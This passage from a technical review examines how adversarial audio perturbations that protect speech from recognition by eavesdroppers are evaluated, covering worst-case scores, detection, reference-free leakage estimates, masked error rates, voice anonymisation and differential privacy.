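| Standard (PGD) | 61.1% | 8.1% to 9.8% | 15.5% | 8.4% |
| Improved for transfer (VMI-FGSM) | 78.8% | 30.3% to 39.1% | 55.4% | 42.4% |
| Muting Whisper | 99.5% | 5.9% to 6.1% | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| Liao and colleagues' method | 75.4% | 67.2% to 71.3% | 57.0% | 70.9% |

The muting attack ranks first against the undefended recogniser, which it almost silences, but last after retraining, when it has practically no effect. Anyone choosing a method from the "no defence" column would therefore pick the one that works worst against the retrained recogniser.

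Liao and colleagues' own method holds up far better, and ten volunteers who transcribed its audio got only 5.47% of the words wrong. But the defences were designed for noise added to a recording, and this method resynthesises the speech, so the 67% to 71% error is for an eavesdropper who prepared for a different attack. The researchers call for defences that account for this kind of change. Until someone retrains a recogniser on such audio, we can't tell whether retraining would defeat the method.

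Cleaning has to be tested on unaltered speech too. In the Chinese half of the study, AudioPure appears to raise the character error rate (CER) on unaltered speech from 6.3% to 27.7%. If so, an attack that scored 26.7% after this cleaning did not increase the error rate. But the 27.7% may be a mistake, because recordings altered by the muting attack had a CER of only 6.0% after the same cleaning.

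### Running several recognisers

An eavesdropper with a stored recording does not have to settle for one transcript. AudioShield's success rates on the seven recognisers in its main test range from 77.2% to 90.6%, but these rates don't reveal how often it defeats all seven on the same clip. If the clips that one recogniser got right were also the ones the others got right, AudioShield would defeat all seven on up to 77% of clips. If the failures were independent, the share would be about 24%:

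*0.906 × 0.778 × 0.801 × 0.811 × 0.772 × 0.800 × 0.854 ≈ 0.24*

If the failures were spread as widely as possible, every clip would have at least one recogniser that transcribed it well enough to count as a failure for AudioShield. The true share of clips on which AudioShield succeeds against every recogniser could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 77%. This range excludes the clips that Jin and colleagues removed for blank or looping transcripts. They could compute the exact share from their existing transcripts by keeping the lowest error for each clip.

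To get that lowest error, an eavesdropper must pick out the most accurate of the seven transcripts. This is easy when one is coherent and the other six are gibberish, but harder when several are fluent and contradict each other. Agreement between recognisers gives some guidance. An eavesdropper may also be able to combine words from different transcripts, which would recover more than the best single transcript.

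### Can the eavesdropper detect the change?

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that AudioShield makes different recognisers produce different transcripts, so an eavesdropper who compares them could realise the audio is protected. They also acknowledge that even a single transcript may be incoherent, which could alert the eavesdropper.

They also tested a detector that needs only one recogniser. It transcribes the opening of a recording on its own and compares the result with the opening of the full transcript. The two should nearly match for ordinary speech, but an attack tends to make them differ by disturbing the recogniser's use of context. The detector's score is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that it rates a randomly chosen altered clip as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 50%.

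| Method | First quarter | First half | First three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioShield | 49.0% | 74.2% | 88.2% |
| AudioShield, weakest setting | 50.4% | 65.1% | 74.5% |
| Neekhara and colleagues' method | 50.6% | 76.0% | 88.3% |
| Zong and colleagues' method | 50.7% | 80.5% | 94.9% |
| AdvDDoS | 50.7% | 76.4% | 88.3% |

Jin and colleagues contradict themselves about how to read the AUC values. They first write that a lower value means more accurate detection, then treat AudioShield's low values as a sign that it resists detection. The second reading is right by the usual definition of AUC. But the eavesdropper chooses how much of the recording to compare, and would choose three quarters because detection works best there. Given one AudioShield clip and one unmodified clip, the detector then picks out the AudioShield clip 88% of the time, about as often as with two of the older methods.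 AudioShield's weaker setting is harder to detect, but in their tests on Google's service, smaller perturbations also had a lower success rate.

An AUC of 88% has different consequences for different speakers. Suppose one call in a thousand is protected, and the detector flags 80% of protected calls and 20% of ordinary ones. Then only about one flagged call in 250 is protected, so the flags are of little use for mass surveillance. But an eavesdropper who already suspects a particular person would learn something from a few flagged calls in a row, and might then decide to listen in person.

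### The lowest error any eavesdropper achieves

A speaker who doesn't know the eavesdropper's system needs the *worst-case score*, the lowest error that any tested combination of recogniser and countermeasure achieves:

*worst case = min over r and c of error(r(c(x′)), y)*

Here *x′* is the altered audio, *y* is what the speaker said, *c* is a countermeasure (or no countermeasure) and *r* is a recogniser. The table compares this score with the average over the same tests. The first row gives success rates and the others give WER.

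| Attack | Recogniser it was built against | Average of all tests | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neekhara and colleagues, at −36 dB | 80.5% | 55.8% | 31.2% |
| Neural Voice Camouflage | 80.2% | 59.1% | 28.0% |
| Gao and colleagues, standard attack on Whisper-tiny | 92.3% | 37.3% | 13.6% |
| Liao and colleagues, standard attack on Whisper-small | 61.1% | 20.3% | 8.1% |
| *Hearing the Unspoken* | 35.6% | about 20% | about 5.5% |

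In each row, the worst case is less than half the figure in the first column, and in the last two rows it is close to the recogniser's clean error.

AudioShield looks steadier. Its success rate averages 81.7% over the seven recognisers, with a low of 77.2% on Qwen-Audio, and its lowest rate with a filter is 74.5%, on iFlytek. But these figures are all for the perturbation trained on "open the door", and in use AudioShield picks at random from several perturbations trained on different phrases. On iFlytek, the one trained on "take a picture" succeeded only 55.9% of the time, and the one trained on "play music" 56.8%. If a speaker's software picked either of those, more than four in ten clips would be exposed even if the eavesdropper tried no countermeasure.

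The average score depends heavily on which recognisers and countermeasures researchers include. Adding several old, fragile recognisers raises it, although no eavesdropper has to use them. Adding recognisers or countermeasures can lower the worst-case score but never raise it, so any published worst-case score is an upper limit on the protection. The average is still useful if the mix of recognisers resembles what real eavesdroppers use, but nobody has published a survey of those recognisers for evaluating these attacks.

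A minimum over many small tests can also be low by chance. If an attack has a true success rate of 80% in every condition, and a researcher tests it in 20 conditions with ten clips each, there is a nearly 50% chance that at least one condition will show five or fewer successes. To correct for this, the researcher can repeat the worst condition with new clips and report the second result.

For someone testing a recogniser's robustness, "worst case" means the opposite, the highest error that any of many attacks causes on that one recogniser. Both numbers can come from the same grid of results, so a paper that uses the term has to state whose worst case it means.

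### Recordings that wait for a better recogniser

An eavesdropper who stores a recording can transcribe it again whenever a new recogniser appears. The speaker can update the software for future calls but can't change audio already intercepted. The protection therefore has to hold against every recogniser released before the content stops being sensitive, which may take a day for a meeting place or a lifetime for a diagnosis.

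Radiya-Dixit, Hong, Carlini and Tramèr made this argument about photographs in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). Tools such as Fawkes and LowKey let people alter their pictures before posting them, so that face recognition systems trained on those pictures fail to identify them later. The researchers pointed out that people alter a picture once and it must then fool all future systems, so this is not an ordinary arms race. A company can train a system on pictures altered with the same public tool, or wait for better technology. The photo tools are meant to corrupt what a system learns, whereas a speech perturbation is meant to make a trained system fail on one recording, but in both cases whoever runs the recogniser has the advantage of moving second.

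Evidence from speech is mixed. Neural Voice Camouflage, built against a recogniser from 2014, lost most of its effect on one from 2020. When Jin and colleagues rebuilt Neekhara and colleagues' 2019 method, it succeeded on only 24.4% of clips with a recent version of Whisper and 31.1% with Google's service, but on 74.6% with iFlytek's. Olivier and Raj argued in 2022 that recognisers had become more vulnerable in some respects, because so many are built on the same few public networks.

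Old recognisers remain available to an eavesdropper, so even if some new ones are worse, the lowest error on a stored recording can fall over time but can't rise. Papers should report each success rate with the date of the test and the version of each recogniser, especially for commercial services, which can change without notice. Researchers could keep their altered recordings and transcribe them again every year to show how quickly the protection weakens.

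## How much privacy does a score represent?

*Content leakage* is the part of what someone said that an eavesdropper can recover from the altered audio. If AudioShield alters a call to a cancer clinic enough to produce a character error rate (CER) of 90%, the eavesdropper can't read the transcript, but the CER doesn't measure what else is exposed. The phone company's records still show who called the clinic, when and for how long. Software may still match the voice to the caller, and anyone who plays the recording may hear that the caller is crying.

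Disguising a speaker's voice does not hide their words. *Exploratory Evaluation of Speech Content Masking* (Williams, Pizzi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a medical recording in which somebody says "My name is James Smith and I have severe depression". Even with the voice disguised, the recording would reveal the speaker's name and illness.

### The case for error rates

Error rates have several advantages as a measure of content leakage. A program can score thousands of clips overnight, and another laboratory with the same audio and the same version of the recogniser should get nearly the same result. Finer measures need more preparation. Rajasekhar and colleagues say the shortage of speech collections with marked names and dates limits their entity scores. An error rate is also concrete, because it measures how well one particular eavesdropper would have done.

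However, a different eavesdropper may do much better. The full results of the smoothing test by Rajasekhar and colleagues show how much the word error rate (WER) depends on the recogniser's training. The columns show the amount of smoothing, and the cells show WER.

| Eavesdropper's recogniser | 125 ms | 250 ms | 375 ms | 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, unprepared | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 125.0% |
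| SpeechBrain, trained on smoothed speech | 60.4% | 106.9% | 123.4% | 126.4% |
| The same, trained further on similar speeches | 41.3% | 78.7% | 97.4% | 112.5% |

The best-prepared recogniser shows a large difference in protection between the lightest smoothing and smoothing three times as strong, but someone who tested only with Whisper would conclude that they protect equally well. A WER near 100% means the recogniser tested recovered almost nothing, but the words may still be in the audio.

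### What an average hides

Jin and colleagues report that AudioShield has an average success rate of 82.36% across the four commercial services. If we assume for now that every success protects the speaker and every failure exposes what was said, and that outcomes are independent, a secret mentioned three times is protected every time with probability 0.8236³, or about 56%. With a fourth mention, the probability falls to 46%, so the secret has more likely than not been exposed.

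The outcomes may well not be independent, and the result depends on how they are related.

| Relation between the three outcomes | Chance that all three are protected |
|---|---|
| They always succeed or fail together | 82% |
| They are independent | 56% |
| No two ever fail together | 47% |

If the same person repeats the same words to the same recogniser, the outcomes will probably be similar, which would put the true figure somewhere between 56% and 82%. But AudioShield picks a perturbation at random each time it processes audio, so each repetition gives the eavesdropper something closer to an independent attempt.

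Similar outcomes also concentrate failures on fewer people. Suppose AudioShield succeeds 98% of the time for half of all speakers and 66.7% of the time for the other half. The average is still about 82%, but a secret spoken three times would stay protected 94% of the time in the first group and only 30% of the time in the second.

The expected number of exposed clips doesn't depend on how the failures cluster. Five minutes of speech contains 100 three-second clips, and about 18 of them would be exposed.

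Some evidence suggests that protection varies this much between people. Chhaglani and colleagues tested Kirigami, a filter that suppresses speech in recordings but keeps other sounds, so that software can still recognise activities such as cooking. At one fixed setting, the phoneme error rate (PER) ranged from 0.45 to 1.0 across utterances. The mean PER was 0.61 for one man with a Canadian accent and 0.94 for another with a German accent. A setting chosen for the average speaker would leave much of the first man's speech recoverable and might filter the second man's more than necessary.

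Individual utterances varied a lot. The standard deviation for the Canadian speaker was 0.30, nearly as large as the gap between the two men. The test set had only 100 clips of about two seconds, so neither mean can be very precise. The comparison also lacks error rates for the unfiltered speech. The recogniser was trained on English audiobooks and may transcribe German-accented speech poorly even without a filter. In that case, some of the second man's apparent protection would disappear against a recogniser with more varied training.

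### Estimating leakage without a reference

Calculating an error rate requires the correct transcript, which a device that filters live speech doesn't have and, for privacy's sake, shouldn't keep. CLEAR, the method Chhaglani and colleagues propose, estimates leakage from the altered audio alone. Its premise is that recognisers with different designs will agree if the words are still recoverable and make different mistakes if they are not. It works as follows:

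1. Several recognisers transcribe the altered audio.
2. The program converts the transcripts to lower case and removes punctuation and extra spaces.
3. For every pair of transcripts, it calculates a similarity between 0 and 1 and subtracts this from 1 to get their disagreement. A blank transcript counts as complete disagreement, even with another blank, because a blank leaks nothing.
4. The CLEAR score is the average disagreement over all pairs.

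A high score suggests that little has leaked. If the score falls below a chosen target, the device can strengthen the filter and check again. It can also warn the user by listing every word that at least two recognisers found.

Chhaglani and colleagues ran six recognisers on the 100 clips at 13 filter settings. A seventh, HuBERT, served as the eavesdropper because it had recovered the most from heavily filtered speech in a preliminary test. Over all 1,300 combinations of clip and setting, the CLEAR score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with HuBERT's PER, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the combinations in the same order. When the researchers averaged the clips at each setting and compared the 13 averages, the correlation was 0.98.

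The 0.98 correlation is not very impressive, because both measures rise as the filter gets stronger, so almost any sensible measure would put the 13 averages in nearly the right order. The 0.80 correlation is more informative, but it also partly reflects differences between settings. CLEAR can be used to identify a badly protected speaker at a fixed setting only if it ranks the clips within that setting correctly, and the researchers do not report the correlation within individual settings.

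CLEAR scores can be converted into estimates of PER with an average error of 0.16, about half the error from always guessing the mean. A clip with an estimated PER of 0.80 could easily have a true PER of 0.64 or 0.96. The estimates are accurate enough to tell a strongly protected clip from a badly exposed one. CLEAR is also fast enough for live use. The best set of three recognisers did as well as all six and took 0.3 seconds to process a two-second clip on a graphics processor.

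The word alerts are less accurate, especially under strong filtering. On average across three settings, the speaker had said 61% of the listed words. The alerts also leave out any word that only one recogniser found, so an empty list doesn't prove that nothing leaked.

Because the score is an average, it can also miss a leak. Suppose two recognisers produce almost the same transcript, with a disagreement of 0.1, and a third returns a blank. The three pairwise disagreements are 0.1, 1 and 1, so the score is 0.7, which suggests fairly good protection even though two recognisers may have understood nearly everything.

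Chhaglani and colleagues tested CLEAR only on filtered speech, which is a more serious limit for untargeted attacks. They used Kirigami and, on ten clips, a filter that removes high frequencies. Filters remove sound, so every recogniser loses the same information. An adversarial perturbation leaves the words audible to people and exploits weaknesses that differ between recognisers. If it fools five recognisers in five different ways and a sixth transcribes the speech perfectly, every pair disagrees. CLEAR would then report strong protection, even though an eavesdropper with the sixth recogniser could read everything. CLEAR could also report too little protection if several recognisers produced the same invented sentence, such as a stock subtitling credit. Running CLEAR on clips altered by AudioShield would show how often these errors happen.

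### Counting mistakes about sensitive words

Some systems are meant to hide only selected words. Williams, Yamagishi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Speech Content Privacy*, define speech content privacy as the ability to conceal sensitive content in speech, and note that what counts as sensitive depends on the situation. They propose a score for such systems, the *masked error rate*, which they call the "mask error rate":

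*masked error rate = (α × L + β × H) / N*

Here *L* is the number of sensitive words that the system failed to hide, *H* is the number of harmless words that it hid by mistake, and *N* is the number of words in the utterance. The weights *α* and *β* set how much each kind of mistake matters.

In the sentence about James Smith, four of the ten words are sensitive: "James", "Smith", "severe" and "depression". Suppose a system hides all of them except "Smith" and also hides "have" by mistake. With both weights at 1, the masked error rate is 2/10, or 20%. If a leaked word counts five times as much as a wrongly hidden one, the rate is 60%, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the weights match. If *β*, the weight on wrongly hidden words, is 0, a system that destroyed the whole recording would get a perfect score.

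Harmless words also change the score, because the denominator counts every word. If the speaker adds 30 harmless words and the system leaves them all intact, the score falls from 20% to 5%, although the surname has still leaked. Reporting a separate count of leaked words would avoid this.

When two people protect their own call, the two kinds of mistake involve different listeners. The eavesdropper's transcript shows which sensitive words leaked, but only a listening test can show which words the friend at the other end missed. An evaluation could combine privacy and usability in one score by taking *L* from the transcript and *H* from the listening test. The privacy part would be much the same as keyword recall.

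Two years after the proposal, Williams, Pizzi and colleagues (2023) noted in *New Challenges for Content Privacy in Speech and Audio* that the original paper included no test of the metric on any task, and that it was unclear how to apply it in practice. The metric also ignores laughter, stuttering and other sounds that may reveal something about the speaker. They criticized older speech privacy standards for rating whole conversations, when a speaker may only need to hide a birth date or part of one.

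In the 2024 test, which hid selected words in recordings of nine speakers, Williams and colleagues measured WER instead. They deleted the hidden words from the reference transcript, so a low WER was the goal. Whisper medium had a WER of 1.2% on unaltered natural speech. The WER rose to 7.7% when they cut the words out, 9.3% when they replaced them with noise and 24.7% when they played them backwards. These figures mostly reflect damage to the rest of the sentence. If the recogniser transcribed a hidden name, that would count as one insertion, the same as any word it made up.

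### Hiding the voice and keeping the words

Voice anonymisation systems aim for a low WER. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 competition in which systems had to hide the speaker's identity while preserving the words and the emotion. A WER of 95% would have been a failure in that competition but would be a success for AudioShield.

The competition measured privacy by the *equal error rate* (EER). A program compares two recordings and decides whether the same person is speaking. Raising its threshold for a match makes it reject more true matches and accept fewer false ones. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where it makes both mistakes at the same rate. It is 0% if the program is always right and 50% if it can only guess.

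The competition also assumed that the attacker has the same anonymisation software as the speaker and trains the comparison program on its output. Studies of untargeted attacks seldom test against such an attacker. The 2026 edition strengthened the attacker further by adding training on a large amount of speech converted to other voices. *LiveAnon* (2026) therefore reports its EERs for the two editions separately and warns against comparing them directly.

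A speaker whose voice is perfectly disguised may still be recognisable from their words. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) calls this "content leakage". In one test, software transcribed the speech and read the text aloud in a new voice. A program given only the sequence of speech sounds and their durations still reached an EER of 34.5%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This was partly because the LibriSpeech readers had read distinctive books.

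In *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in telephone conversations. They made the test hard by pairing conversations by the same person on different topics, and conversations by different people on the same topic. The attacker therefore had to rely on habits of speech such as vocabulary and phrasing. With the voices disguised, the attacker identified speakers better as it collected more utterances from each. Rewriting the conversations with a language model reduced the attacker's performance to roughly chance.

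Their attacker had ordinary transcripts of understandable speech, so it isn't clear how much personal style would survive in transcripts garbled by a perturbation. But the result shows that utterances that are harmless individually can be revealing together. The same can happen with content. A first name in one sentence, a street in another and a workplace in a third may identify someone, although no single sentence would. Tests on separate clips of a few seconds, such as AudioShield's, can't detect this. An evaluation on whole calls could count the distinct facts the eavesdropper recovers at least once and measure how that count grows with the length of the call.

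### What a formal guarantee would require

An error rate describes what certain eavesdroppers achieved. *Differential privacy* instead limits what any eavesdropper could achieve. Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?*, use a version called local differential privacy, in which each person's data is randomised before release. A randomised method *A* satisfies it if, for any two inputs *x₁* and *x₂* and any set *S* of possible outputs,

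*Pr[A(x₁) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(x₂) in S]*

Here *ε* is the *privacy budget*, not the limit on a perturbation's size. With a small budget, the output would look nearly the same whichever input produced it. Suppose an eavesdropper thinks two speakers are equally likely. With a budget of 1, the released audio can make the eavesdropper at most 73% sure of the right one. With a budget of 10, the limit is 99.995%, so the guarantee offers almost no protection.

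The limit holds even for recognisers that nobody has built yet, because no further processing of the output can weaken it. Testing existing recognisers cannot establish a limit that covers future ones.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues apply the guarantee to the speaker's voice. Their software transcribes the speech and then synthesises it from the transcript. For the new voice, it either adds random noise to a numerical description of the speaker's voice or uses the voice of one of 527 donors, chosen partly at random. The software does not change the transcript, so the guarantee does not cover the words.

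With the noise method, budgets below about 2,600 added so much noise that the synthesiser often seemed to fail, and a budget of 2,600 is already too large for the guarantee to mean anything. With donor voices, at budgets up to about 100, an attacker could only guess who was speaking, and the speech stayed clear. The guarantee is strong only at the low end of that range, so at a budget of 100 the evidence for privacy comes from the tests, as it does for an error rate. *DP-VOXLET* (2026), another method with a formal guarantee for the voice, reached an EER of up to 41.2% on the 2024 competition's test. Only six of the 36 competing systems had exceeded 40%, and none of them offered a guarantee.

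Averages can also mislead. With the noise method at a budget of about 2,500, the EER was close to that of random guessing, but an attacker who accepted only 1% of false matches could still confirm 20% to 30% of the true ones, so some speakers remained easy to identify.

Budgets also add up when someone releases several recordings. Five recordings with a budget of 1 each have a total budget of 5, which raises the eavesdropper's maximum certainty from 73% to 99.3%. Using the same donor voice for all of a person's recordings avoids this, because the software makes the random choice only once.

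Applying the same guarantee to the words would make an ordinary call useless, because it limits what everyone can learn from the audio, including the friend at the other end. With a budget of 1, a friend who thought "nine" and "five" equally likely would choose correctly at most 73% of the time. If the friend can understand the words from the audio, a good enough recogniser could too. Protection that leaves speech understandable to anyone who hears it must therefore rely on the weaknesses of current recognisers. The alternative is to give the friend something the eavesdropper lacks, such as a decryption key.

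### One recording, several leaks

Speech recorded for a medical test can reveal a person's words, identity and diagnosis, so it is useful for checking which of these each score measures. *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech via Targeted Adversarial Obfuscation* (Kenne, Anaadumba and Alam, 2026) used 552 recordings of people describing a picture, 309 of them from people with Alzheimer's disease. Its method is meant to hide the words and the speaker's identity while keeping the pauses, pitch and rhythm that help software detect dementia.

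| What could leak | Reported result | What weakens the claim of privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Whisper's WER was 100% | No listeners took part |
| Identity | EER of 54% after protection | The EER was already 53% before it |
| Diagnosis | Detection score (F1) fell only from 0.83 to 0.79 | The method preserves this information on purpose |

The paper presents the WER of 100% as protection against a human eavesdropper, although Whisper produced the transcripts. It also reports STOI scores of 0.76 and 0.84 for the two groups as a sign that the speech stayed fairly intelligible. If the speech did stay intelligible, a human eavesdropper could understand it. Plain random noise raised the WER to between 74% and 92%, and the paper gives no WER for the unaltered recordings, so it is hard to tell how much the perturbation's design contributed. The words were also not very secret, because everyone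 described the same well-known picture.

The identity result is little evidence that the protection hides who is speaking, since the program was already guessing on the original recordings. The paper also gives two different EERs for its main identification test, 59.7% in the text and 49.8% in a table. A better test would use a program that can recognise these speakers in the original recordings and measure how much the protection reduces its accuracy.

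The diagnosis is probably the most sensitive fact in these recordings, and an eavesdropper with similar detection software could still infer it. The perturbation meant to protect speakers might even help reveal the diagnosis, because it was about 4 decibels stronger, relative to the speech, in the recordings of people with dementia than in the others.
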